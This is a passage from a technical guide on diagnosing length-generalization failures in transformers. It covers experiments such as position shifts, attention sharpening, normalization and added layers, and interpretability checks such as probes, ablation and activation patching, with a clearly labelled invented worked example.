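For counting tasks, plotting each answer against the true count distinguishes errors that an accuracy curve would show as the same drop. Correct answers lie on a diagonal line. Merging should scatter answers close to that line. The lost hundreds in Gemini 3.7 Flash form a second line parallel to it, and a model that keeps giving the same round number produces a horizontal line.

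## Choosing experiments that separate the remaining explanations

After plotting accuracy against length, depth and counts, a researcher often still has two or three explanations that fit. The next experiment should be one where those explanations predict different results.

### Changing a trained network or training a new one

Some experiments keep the trained network's weights fixed. A researcher can change the inputs, shift the position numbers, use more precise arithmetic or scale the attention scores. Any resulting change in accuracy is evidence about the network that produced the original curve. Other experiments, such as adding layers or lengthening the training strings, require training a new network. The new network may solve the task differently, so its curve is only indirect evidence about the original network.

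Delétang and colleagues, for example, trained recurrent networks with stack memory to reverse strings. A network trained on strings of fewer than ten symbols failed on longer strings, but one trained on longer strings generalized. They suspect that the first network stored a lookup table and the second learned the algorithm.

*SHAPE* (2021) deliberately made transformers give the same results wherever the input started, by shifting all positions by a random amount during training. Testing such a network for position dependence doesn't show whether a network with the same design but ordinary training depends on position.

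It therefore makes sense to start with experiments on the trained network, which also take less compute. If retraining is necessary, the researcher should also retrain several copies of the original design, because a new seed alone can change the curve.

### What each mechanism predicts

Each cell in this table gives the expected change from the original results. "Limit" means the length, depth or count at which accuracy falls. The experiments in the last two columns require retraining.

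| Mechanism | Shift a short input to later positions | Fix length, vary one property | Use more precise numbers | Sharpen attention as length grows | Raise the maximum training length | Add layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages that crowd together | none | errors at small margins | later decline, if rounding is the cause | none or worse | later decline | no set change |
| Attention that spreads out | none | errors when other tokens resemble the target | none | later decline, if the target scores highest | later decline | no set change |
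| Position-bound lookup | fails past trained positions | none | none | none | cliff moves to the new maximum | none |
| Shortcut limited by layers | none | errors above a fixed depth or number of steps | none | none | none | limit rises with each layer |
| Vectors for only some depths | none | errors above a fixed depth | none, unless rounding merges them | small gain near the limit | limit rises if strings are also deeper | no set change |
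| Table of counts | none, unless tied to positions | errors at rare counts | none | none or worse | limit rises with the common counts | no set change |
| Copying by matching | none | errors at repeated stretches | none | none | fewer errors, if repeats are longer | no set change |

Raising the maximum training length changes most of the curves, so a change alone is weak evidence. The most exact prediction is for the position-bound lookup, where training on up to 80 tokens instead of 40 should move the cliff from 41 to 81. But a failure that follows the training length does not prove that positions are the cause. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, networks without position encoding also failed past the trained range on languages with no C-RASP program.

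A failure that persists after longer training is also inconclusive, because no general formula gives the training length a task needs, as Zetzsche and colleagues note.

Accuracy can change with length in the same way whether a model uses a table of counts or a position-bound lookup, because longer random strings contain more 1s, usually 31 to 49 in a string of 80 bits. To tell the two mechanisms apart, a researcher can keep the training length at 40 and train on more strings with 30 or more 1s. Accuracy on high counts should then improve only if the model uses a table of counts.

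Sharpening means multiplying all attention scores by a factor above 1 before the softmax, which moves weight towards the highest-scoring tokens. It doesn't change an even average, because equal scores stay equal, but it can distort a count that depends on a particular ratio of weights. In the counting construction of Shaffy and colleagues, an end marker gets 20,000 times as much attention as a space. Multiplying all scores by 1.1 increases this ratio to about 54,000. If the rest of the network stays the same, its output for 50 spaces in a string of 100 symbols drops from about 50 to 18.5.

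The table omits errors that accumulate over a long answer, because these experiments do not separate them well from spreading attention. If stray attention causes the accumulating errors, sharpening attention should reduce them too. Splitting the answer into shorter pieces is a better test.

### Shifting the positions

A position shift numbers the tokens of a short input from k+1 instead of from 1, without changing the text or the distances between tokens. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to language models with learned absolute encodings. The models had to assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Accuracy fell considerably in all of them except RoBERTa. GPT-2 assigned more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability at a shift of zero.

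All the shifted positions were within the models' position tables, so a position-dependent rule can fail before the input reaches the end of the table. Among OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the shift affected the larger ones more.

Part of the initial drop in accuracy came from the test itself. Some of these models rely on a special marker at the first position, and accuracy improved when Sinha and colleagues left it there and shifted only the sentence. It improved again when they put an end-of-sentence marker before the sentence, as in much of the training text. Without these controls, they would have overestimated the models' dependence on position.

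The shift test can't rule out a rule tied to trained distances if the model uses a relative encoding, including rotary encoding, because a shift then changes nothing by design. If the model instead learns a vector for each position, shifting the input past the last trained position adds untrained vectors, which can disrupt any computation. The "none" entries in the table therefore assume that the later positions have trained vectors or come from a fixed formula.

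### Sharpening attention

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention must spread out as inputs grow if its scores stay within fixed bounds. With n tokens and a difference of δ between the highest and lowest scores, no token can receive more than

e^δ / n

of the weight. On an input of about 4,000 tokens, the average δ in the language model Gemma 2B was 5.69, which limits a head with that difference to about 7% on any one token. Some heads had differences of up to 14.78, at which the bound imposes no limit at this length.

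To keep the same attention weight, a target's score lead must grow with the logarithm of n. A lead of 5 over every other token gives the target 91% of the weight among 16 tokens but only 13% among 1,000. Multiplying all the scores by 2.5 raises the 13% to over 99%. Sharpening can therefore undo the spread completely if the target still has the highest score.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, shows both possible outcomes of this test. One task comes from the card game SET, where three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour, is the same on all three or different on all three. Six small attention layers learned to decide whether any two cards on a table of eight complete a set with a card in hand. On tables of 364 cards their mean accuracy was 72.0%, and three of the six were at chance. Multiplying the scores without changing the weights gave:

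| Scores multiplied by | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | all weight on the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 83.1% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The layers had almost always ranked the right pair of cards highest, and the errors came from the weight on the other pairs.

The same test failed on maximum retrieval, in which a network reads a set of items, each with a priority and one of ten classes, and names the class of the highest-priority item. Mohsenvand trained softmax networks on sets of up to 16 items. On sets of 4,096, putting all the weight on the highest-scoring item gave only 36.3% accuracy.

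The scores in these networks were slightly wrong because each class had a learned offset, a small bonus or penalty of 0.002 to 0.006 of the priority range. With 16 items, neighbouring priorities are typically about 0.06 apart, so the offsets rarely matter. With 4,096 items, they are about 0.00024 apart, so an offset can span 8 to 25 items. Accuracy predicted from the offsets alone was within 0.5 percentage points of each network's actual accuracy at this size. More precise arithmetic would not help, because the error is in the trained weights.

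A network that compared priorities directly inside the layer also failed on 4,096 items, with 42% accuracy. Its accuracy rose to at least 99.96% when Mohsenvand put all the weight on the best scores. Both designs lost accuracy as sets grew, but this sharpening restored accuracy only in the second. These are small, specially designed networks, so the results show that the test can separate the two causes, but they don't show which is more common in large transformers.

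Veličković and colleagues had earlier tried a milder form of sharpening on maximum retrieval, adjusting its strength to how spread out the attention was. They avoided putting all the weight on one item because this would lower accuracy wherever a wrong item scored highest. Their method raised mean accuracy without retraining, from 70.1% to 72.5% at 512 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384, where guessing gives 10%. These small gains are consistent with Mohsenvand's finding that many of the errors come from the ranking.

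The same adjustment did not work well without retraining when Veličković and colleagues tested it on a larger model, Gemma 2B, using thirty algorithms written out as text. Numbers in that text often take several tokens, so attention should not be concentrated on just one. Fine-tuning the model with the adjustment in place improved results on nearly all thirty tasks. However, the model could have learned to use the new attention rule during fine-tuning, so this result does not show that spread-out attention caused the original failures.

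### Normalization and sharpening in one experiment

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, combined both kinds of experiment. They trained one-layer networks with a single attention head on inputs of up to 16 tokens, with and without layer normalization after attention. They tested each version with and without the sharpening method of Veličković and colleagues, which does not change the weights. The two tasks were maximum retrieval and dictionary lookup, in which the network finds the value stored under a given key. Neither task depends on token order, so position encodings could not affect the results. The table gives mean accuracy over 100 runs.

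| Task and number of tokens | Original | Normalization | Sharpening | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum retrieval, 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 84.0% |
| Maximum retrieval, 4,096 | 44.2% | 49.2% | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| Dictionary lookup, 1,024 | 67.6% | 71.7% | 67.8% | 71.7% |
| Dictionary lookup, 4,096 | 38.7% | 44.1% | 38.6% | 44.5% |

On maximum retrieval at 4,096 tokens, normalization added 5 percentage points, sharpening added 10, and the two together added nearly 15. If both had repaired the same fault, the combined gain would probably have been smaller than the sum. On dictionary lookup, sharpening made almost no difference at these lengths. A wrong entry may have had the highest score, or the sharpening rule, devised for maximum retrieval, may not have suited this task. Recording how often the correct entry scores highest would distinguish these explanations.

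Li and colleagues tried normalization because averaging over more tokens makes attention outputs more alike. For n independent random tokens, the outputs' standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so it is about 16 times smaller at 4,096 tokens than at 16. The feed-forward network that receives these outputs was not trained on such small differences. Normalization restores the outputs' overall size, but the variation in individual entries still shrinks.

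The gain from normalization is weaker evidence about the original networks, because adding normalization required training new ones. Without layer normalization's learned scale and shift, rescaling gave about 3 of the 5 points at 4,096 tokens, so restoring size explains only part of the improvement. Even with both changes, accuracy stayed far below the 99% that the networks reached at 16 tokens, so most of the loss has some other cause or needs a stronger repair.

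Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, found a similar benefit across more tasks. For each type of normalization, they compared the results of at least 100 networks with randomly chosen training settings, so their conclusion was less likely to depend on one lucky run. Normalizing after attention improved accuracy on longer inputs in maximum retrieval, bracket strings with limited depth and one of two simple languages of 0s and 1s, but it made little difference on the other language. That language is a useful comparison because a change that helped every task equally might just make training easier.

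### Testing a suspected cause in both ways

Unusual attention on failed inputs does not prove that attention caused the failure. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) studied transformers that infer a numerical rule from examples in their input. When the examples came from a different distribution than in training, accuracy fell and attention became more concentrated. Flattening the trained network's attention did not restore accuracy, possibly because the other weights had not adapted to the change. But training a new network with flatter attention, which let the other weights adapt, did not restore accuracy either. Together, these results are good evidence that concentrated attention was not the main cause.

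Varying how the correction grows with length can also help. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compared three versions of a language model on finding a statement hidden in a long text. Performance on long texts was limited without sharpening, better when attention scores were multiplied by a constant 1.5, and best when they were multiplied by a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position. If attention had been too flat by the same amount at every length, the constant should have been enough.

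A repair that fails on some tasks is also informative. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), networks whose attention can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero reached 96.4% on a retrieval task at 256 times the training length. However, every attention method in the study failed at sorting beyond four times the training length. The spread of attention across irrelevant tokens is therefore unlikely to be the only obstacle to sorting, although these networks were newly trained too.

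### Adding layers

If each layer performs one step of a computation, adding a layer should extend the limit by a predictable amount. The languages in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* consist of alternating blocks of a's and b's, and the theory predicts that k layers can handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. In the experiments, the largest number of blocks with at least 95% accuracy rose by one with each added layer, from three with one layer to eleven with nine. With ten layers, accuracy on twelve blocks was only 62%, so the prediction was less reliable for the deepest networks.

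Delétang and colleagues show what can go wrong with such a test. They trained transformers with relative position encodings on Even Pairs, the task of checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match. After 100,000 training steps, the best of 30 runs for each number of layers scored:

| Layers | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on lengths 41 to 500 | 90.2% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 50.1% | 50.1% |

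Chance is 50%. The task requires a single comparison, so a shortage of layers cannot explain any of these scores. Training for 100 times as long raised the five-layer score to 97.5% but left the networks with 20 and 25 layers at 50.1%.

The deepest networks may have failed to learn even the training lengths, or they may have learned a rule that works only at those lengths. We can't tell which from the scores, because they cover only strings longer than those in training. Depth doesn't always prevent learning, since the best run with 25 layers scored 93.0% on sorting after a million steps. After ten million steps the score was only 65.1%, so the number of training steps can also change the result.

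A fall in accuracy after adding layers is not evidence against a layer limit, and a rise is not enough to confirm one. Researchers should report accuracy within the trained range for every number of layers and check whether the limit moves by the predicted amount. A useful control is a wider network with the original number of layers and about as many weights as the deeper one.

### A worked diagnosis

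All the numbers in this example are invented. A four-layer network decides whether strings with two types of bracket are balanced. It trained on strings of up to 40 tokens, with a sine-and-cosine position encoding. Half of the test strings are balanced, and the others have one closing bracket of the wrong type, which leaves the nesting depth unchanged. The results are:

| Length | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
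|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings deeper than 4 | 2% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 89% | 75% | 65% |

The decline looks gradual from the accuracy row alone, so crowded averages or spreading attention would be reasonable first guesses. A position-bound lookup is less likely because accuracy is still 89% at twice the longest training length.

The researcher then splits the strings by depth. At every length, accuracy is 99% on strings up to depth 4 and 50% on deeper ones. The whole curve follows from

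accuracy = 99% − 49 points × (share of strings deeper than 4)

For example, this gives 74.5% at 120 tokens. Length has no effect once depth is fixed, so the slope comes from the mix of test strings. Crowded averages or spreading attention should also have lowered accuracy on long, shallow strings.

Next, the researcher moves 20-token strings to positions starting at 120. Accuracy stays at 99% on the shallow strings and 50% on the deep ones, so the depth limit does not depend on where the string starts. Running the network in float32 instead of bfloat16 changes nothing either, so rounding is unlikely to be merging the vectors for different depths.

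The two remaining explanations are that each layer handles one level of nesting, and that the network learned distinct vectors for only four depths because deeper strings were rare in training. The researcher trains six-layer networks on the same data, and they score 99% up to depth 6 and 50% beyond. The layer explanation predicted exactly this limit, while the other gave no reason to expect it.

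However, the six-layer networks are new, and their extra layers may have helped training find vectors for two more depths. Networks with five and eight layers would be a stricter test, since their limits should be at depths 5 and 8. The researcher should also retrain the four-layer design with many more strings of depth 5 and 6. If it then handles those depths, a shortage of layers was not the cause. This is plausible because Yao and colleagues' construction handles ten levels with two layers.

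Even if all these tests support a layer limit, they would not show what operation each layer performs. The network might cancel matching pairs, or it might find each bracket's partner in some other way that takes one layer per level. The level-by-level construction of Yao and colleagues guarantees only depth 3 with four layers, so the invented network, which reaches depth 4, must differ from it in at least some details.

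## Checking the inferred mechanism inside the network

Experiments on inputs and outputs can narrow down the explanations for a curve, but they don't show how the network computes its answers. To find out, researchers record its activations, the intermediate vectors it computes, and then change some of them.

### Reading, removing and restoring

A probe tests whether a quantity can be read from the activations. To probe for nesting depth, a researcher runs the network on many bracket strings, records the vector at each token and fits a simple formula, usually a linear one, that predicts depth from the vector. If the formula also works on new strings, the vectors contain the depth, but the network may not use it.

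Ablation removes something and measures the effect on the answers. A researcher can replace a layer's output with zeros or with its average, or remove a single direction u (a vector of length 1) from an activation h:

new h = h − (h · u) u

The researcher masks attention to a token by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. Almost any damage to the network can lower accuracy, so ablation needs a control, such as removing the same number of random directions.

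In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on an input it gets right and on a similar one it gets wrong, then copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the second answer becomes right, that activation contained information the second run was missing. To study a failure on long strings, the researcher can use a shorter string with the same answer for the first run, although activations that depend on position may not work when copied to a different position.

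The table lists results that would support or count against each explanation, if the researcher tests the inputs that the network gets wrong.

| Explanation | Supporting result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Averages that crowd together | vectors for neighbouring counts overlap, and moving them apart repairs the answer | the vectors that the answer depends on stay well separated |
| Attention that spreads out | putting all the weight on the highest-scoring token repairs the answer | a wrong token scores highest |
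| Position-bound lookup | attention stays at a trained position while the target moves | attention still peaks at the target |
| Shortcut limited by layers | each layer matches one more level, or doubles the number of combined steps | one layer matches brackets at every depth |
| Vectors for only some depths | vectors for deeper levels overlap, and attention goes to the wrong level | attention still finds the right bracket |
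| Table of counts | removing certain units spoils only certain counts | the same units matter equally for every count |
| Copying by matching | removing the matching heads stops the copying | copying continues without them |

### Good accuracy with different attention patterns

Attention patterns are easy to inspect, and the obvious one to look for in bracket tasks comes from Yao and colleagues' construction, in which the second layer attends to the most recent bracket still open. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks with one attention head on strings of fewer than 28 tokens, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not show the expected pattern, and networks that differed only in their random starting weights had different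 patterns.

The comparison between two networks sums the squared differences between their attention weights. On one 16-token string, the average difference between networks was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. This is weaker evidence that the networks attend differently than it seems, because random patterns spread attention over many tokens and so differ little from each other. Two networks that always attended to different single tokens would differ by about 30. A further experiment on 19-token strings gives clearer evidence, since the second layers of two-layer networks differed by 7 to 9 and the third layers of three-layer networks by 24 to 26. Random patterns differed by 3.3, and the maximum was about 36.

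So many patterns can work because a closed pair of brackets has no effect on which closing bracket must come next. The second layer outputs a weighted sum of vectors from all the tokens so far. Suppose an opening bracket contributes a vector b and its partner contributes −b. Every closed pair then cancels, and the sum depends only on the brackets still open. If each combination of bracket type and depth has its own b, the feed-forward network can find the deepest open bracket and output its type. This works even if attention is spread evenly over the whole string. If attention is uneven, the condition for each pair becomes

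(weight on opening × its vector) + (weight on closing × its vector) = 0

Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer network whose first layer represents only the type and depth of each bracket must meet this balance condition to predict optimally at every length. They insert more and more copies of a closed pair into a string. If each copy leaves a remainder r, then β copies add βr to the sum. Layer normalization rescales the sum to a fixed magnitude, so for large β the result points almost exactly in the direction of r. That direction does not depend on which bracket is still open, so the network can no longer predict the right closing bracket.

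A flat accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence of where a network attends, but better evidence that closed pairs nearly cancel. Imperfect cancellation could also produce a gradual decline. If each copy of a pair leaves a remainder 1% as large as the open bracket's contribution, the remainders from a hundred copies add up to the size of that contribution.

Wen and colleagues tested this on strings of 400 to 500 tokens and found that networks with larger remainders tended to be less accurate. They then trained networks with a penalty for any change in output when balanced brackets were added before the string. The penalty reduced the remainders and improved accuracy on long strings. In a second experiment, which used unfinished strings, the penalty still helped, but the size of the remainder no longer predicted accuracy. The remainder is therefore a plausible cause of the decline in accuracy,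 though its size does not reliably predict that decline.

### Information that the network contains but hardly needs

Other bracket networks learn the expected pattern. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* studies two-layer networks with one attention head, trained on 20 to 40 bracket types and maximum depths of 10 to 18. When these networks had to predict a closing bracket, about 98% or more of the second layer's attention went to the matching opening bracket. The larger task may explain why they differ from Wen and colleagues' networks. Cancelling pairs requires a separate vector for each combination of type and depth, so Wen and colleagues' task needs 8 vectors and this one needs at least 200. The main networks' activations had only 64 entries.

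Probes could recover nesting depth from these networks, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, and could partly recover the distance between brackets in the tree formed by the nesting. The researchers then removed different parts of the networks and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. The first three rows of the table summarise four networks trained on harder tasks, and the last two rows come from the base network.

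| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mask attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 |
| Mask attention to a random token | −0.014 |
| Remove the directions that encode depth | 0 |
| Remove 8 directions that encode distance | −0.015 |
| Remove 8 random directions | −0.485 |

Masking the matching bracket left accuracy between 2% and 5%, about what guessing among 20 to 40 types would give. So the network gets the bracket's type only through this attention.

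Activation patching located the step at which the bracket type reaches the position of the prediction. The researchers replaced an opening bracket with one of another type, so that the network predicted the wrong closing bracket, and then copied in activations from the original string. At the position of the prediction, activations from before the second layer's attention never restored the correct answer, while those from after it always did. As the paper acknowledges, the network's design guarantees the successes, because the remaining steps use only the activation at that position. The evidence therefore comes from the failures, which show that the type had not reached that position before the second layer's attention.

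The network may still use depth. The probes read depth from the last layer's output, after attention has found the matching bracket. If the researchers removed depth at the same point, the removal came too late to affect the search. In an appendix, they instead removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys that determine the second layer's attention. The share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 directions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They conclude that these directions help form the attention pattern but are not sufficient for it. This test had no control with random directions, and removing 8 random directions did great damage elsewhere, so part of the drop may come from general disruption.

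The networks also scored at least 99.4% in separate tests on longer and deeper strings. Those strings were apparently new only to the probes, so the scores are not evidence of length generalization. The base network had trained on strings of up to 512 tokens and depths of up to 10, while the probes for these tests were fitted to strings of at most 64 tokens or a depth of at most 4. The correlation for depth fell to 0.18 on strings of 128 tokens or more and to 0.38 at depths of 8 or more. A probe can therefore fail on long inputs that the network still handles correctly. Researchers should fit a new probe to long strings before concluding that a network loses track of depth on them.

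Another network, trained from different starting weights, reached similar accuracy by finding the matching bracket in its first layer instead of its second. An accuracy curve would not distinguish it from the others.

### Simplified networks on new depths and lengths

Researchers often study a simplified version of a network, for instance one that keeps only the few directions in which the activations vary most, and assume that it behaves like the original. Friedman and colleagues tested this assumption on the two-layer bracket networks whose accuracy was about 75% on strings nested more deeply than in training.

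They reduced the second layer's queries and keys from 32 dimensions to as few as four, using 1,000 training strings to choose which directions to keep. On bracket arrangements from training, the four-dimensional version matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified version did poorly at nesting depths 11 and 12, where the original sometimes succeeded. Replacing each query and key with the nearest of a few typical vectors also worked less well on new arrangements and depths.

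The retained directions captured coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even. That was often enough for familiar strings, but new strings required finer distinctions. An explanation based on the four-dimensional version would fit the flat part of the accuracy curve but predict that the model starts failing at shorter inputs than it actually does.

By contrast, putting all the second layer's attention on the highest-scoring token slightly raised accuracy at new depths, so an explanation that ignored stray attention would predict too few failures there. On the other test strings, this version matched the original almost exactly.

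They found similar gaps in networks trained to predict the next character of Java programs. In one test, they reduced a single attention head from 64 dimensions to 16 and looked at words that had already appeared in the program. Among characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified version made the same prediction for 75% in Java and for as few as 61% in other programming languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code nested more deeply than in training, perhaps because nearby text often indicates which bracket to close.

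In a separate test of length, the networks translated simple commands into sequences of actions. They were trained on examples of up to 26 tokens and tested on examples of up to 40. The original network was right about 60% of the time, and the match between it and its simplified versions was slightly but consistently worse on the longer examples.

Anyone who uses a simplified network to explain an accuracy curve should plot the simplified network's curve next to the original's. If the two curves diverge at the length or depth where the original network begins to fail, the simplification has removed or repaired something relevant to the failure.

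### A correct count with a wrong answer

In Venkatesh's study of miscounting, probes recovered the right count even where a model's answer was wrong. The study's five models had to count the word "apple" in a list that repeated it ten times, separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The two larger Qwen models correctly answered 10.

Venkatesh fitted the probes to lists of 3 to 15 repeated words. In the middle and later layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the probes were more accurate for repeated words than for different words, even though the model got ten-word lists right only when the words were different.

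To see where the wrong answer came from, Venkatesh applied the model's final output step to its intermediate activations, which shows the number it would favour at each stage. In Llama-3.2-3B, 10 was ahead when the ten-word list reached layer 26 of 28. The feed-forward network in that layer then changed the leading answer to 14. Venkatesh replaced this network's output with its average on lists of different words, which gave these answers:

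| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after the replacement | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Three answers are right and the others miss by one, which is good evidence that this layer causes much of the error. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-1B, because 12 was already the leading answer before the critical layer for every tested length from 7 to 15, so the layer mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. Setting the layer's feed-forward output to zero never corrected a wrong answer. For 12 or 15 words, it changed the answer from 8 to 16.

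The probes could also simply have read the length of the prompt instead of a count, because the lists differed only in their number of words. Length is enough to work out the answer in an unbroken list, but finding it with a probe would not show that the model had counted the apples. Adding different amounts of unrelated text before the list would separate prompt length from the count.

An accuracy curve would be misleading about these failures. Llama-3.2-3B kept answering 14 as lists grew from ten words to about 30, so its accuracy would be near zero except at 14 words. A researcher might infer that the model cannot store counts of ten or more. But it answered correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the same ten words, and layer 26 then favoured the right answer over 14. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply because a model starts giving a fixed response at a certain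 length, even if it still has the information needed to answer correctly.

### Extracting a whole program

A stricter check is to extract a complete program from a network and compare the two on longer inputs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this for small networks with learned absolute position encodings. They rewrote each network as a program whose lines correspond to its attention and feed-forward steps, then deleted or simplified lines as long as the outputs stayed nearly the same. They counted an extraction as successful if the program and the network agreed on every scored output for at least 90% of strings. The networks had trained on strings of fewer than 50 tokens, and the comparison included strings of up to 150 tokens.

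| Networks | Tasks with an extracted program |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, accurate on longer strings | 8 of 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, not accurate on longer strings | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, accurate on longer strings | 9 of 14 |
| Formal languages, not accurate on longer strings | 0 of 3 |

The programs can be very short. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the direct translation of a four-layer network had about 16 million lines, but the final program had only three, which average the symbols and choose the most common. For brackets of one type nested up to four deep, the program also averages over all the tokens, then allows the string to end when the shares of opening and closing brackets are equal.

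These results support reading a flat curve as a sign of a simple general program, at least in small networks. But the method does not find every such program. It failed for five languages on which the networks were accurate. Even when a program matches the network on 90% of strings, the two may disagree on rare inputs, which may be the ones where the network fails.

### Which explanations have support from inside

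Copying by matching has the strongest support. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted a program for copying unique tokens. It performs the same two steps as the induction heads that Veitsman and colleagues switched off in GPT-2. Neither result covers strings with repeated tokens.

The position-bound lookup also has good support in small networks. Singh and colleagues saw attention stay at a trained position in one-layer transformers with no feed-forward network, where the attention pattern is most of the mechanism. The same observation would be weaker evidence in deeper networks.

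The extracted bracket programs confirm that trained networks compute averages. The evidence that crowding causes errors is weaker because it comes mainly from plots of merging clusters in one of Delétang and colleagues' networks, not from an intervention. The merging of repeated tokens does not explain Llama-3.2-3B's errors on short lists, since one late layer accounts for much of them. Merging may still contribute to errors on much longer runs, where Dai and Fan could not recover the exact count.

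For nested brackets, the interventions support the idea that the network searches for the matching bracket, as in Yao and colleagues' construction. Friedman and colleagues' plots also show that the vectors for new depths lie closer together than those for trained depths. That fits a network with distinct vectors for only some depths, but the researchers did not test whether moving the vectors apart would restore accuracy.

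The evidence for tables of counts and for shortcuts limited by layers is still mainly test accuracy. Patching could test the second explanation in the invented four-layer bracket network from the worked diagnosis. A researcher would change the type of an opening bracket and record the first layer at which the change affects the position of the matching closing bracket. If each layer handles one level of nesting, the innermost pairs should be affected after the first layer, the pairs around them after the second, and so on. If pairs at every depth are affected at the same layer, the network is not working level by level, even if adding two layers raised its depth limit by two.
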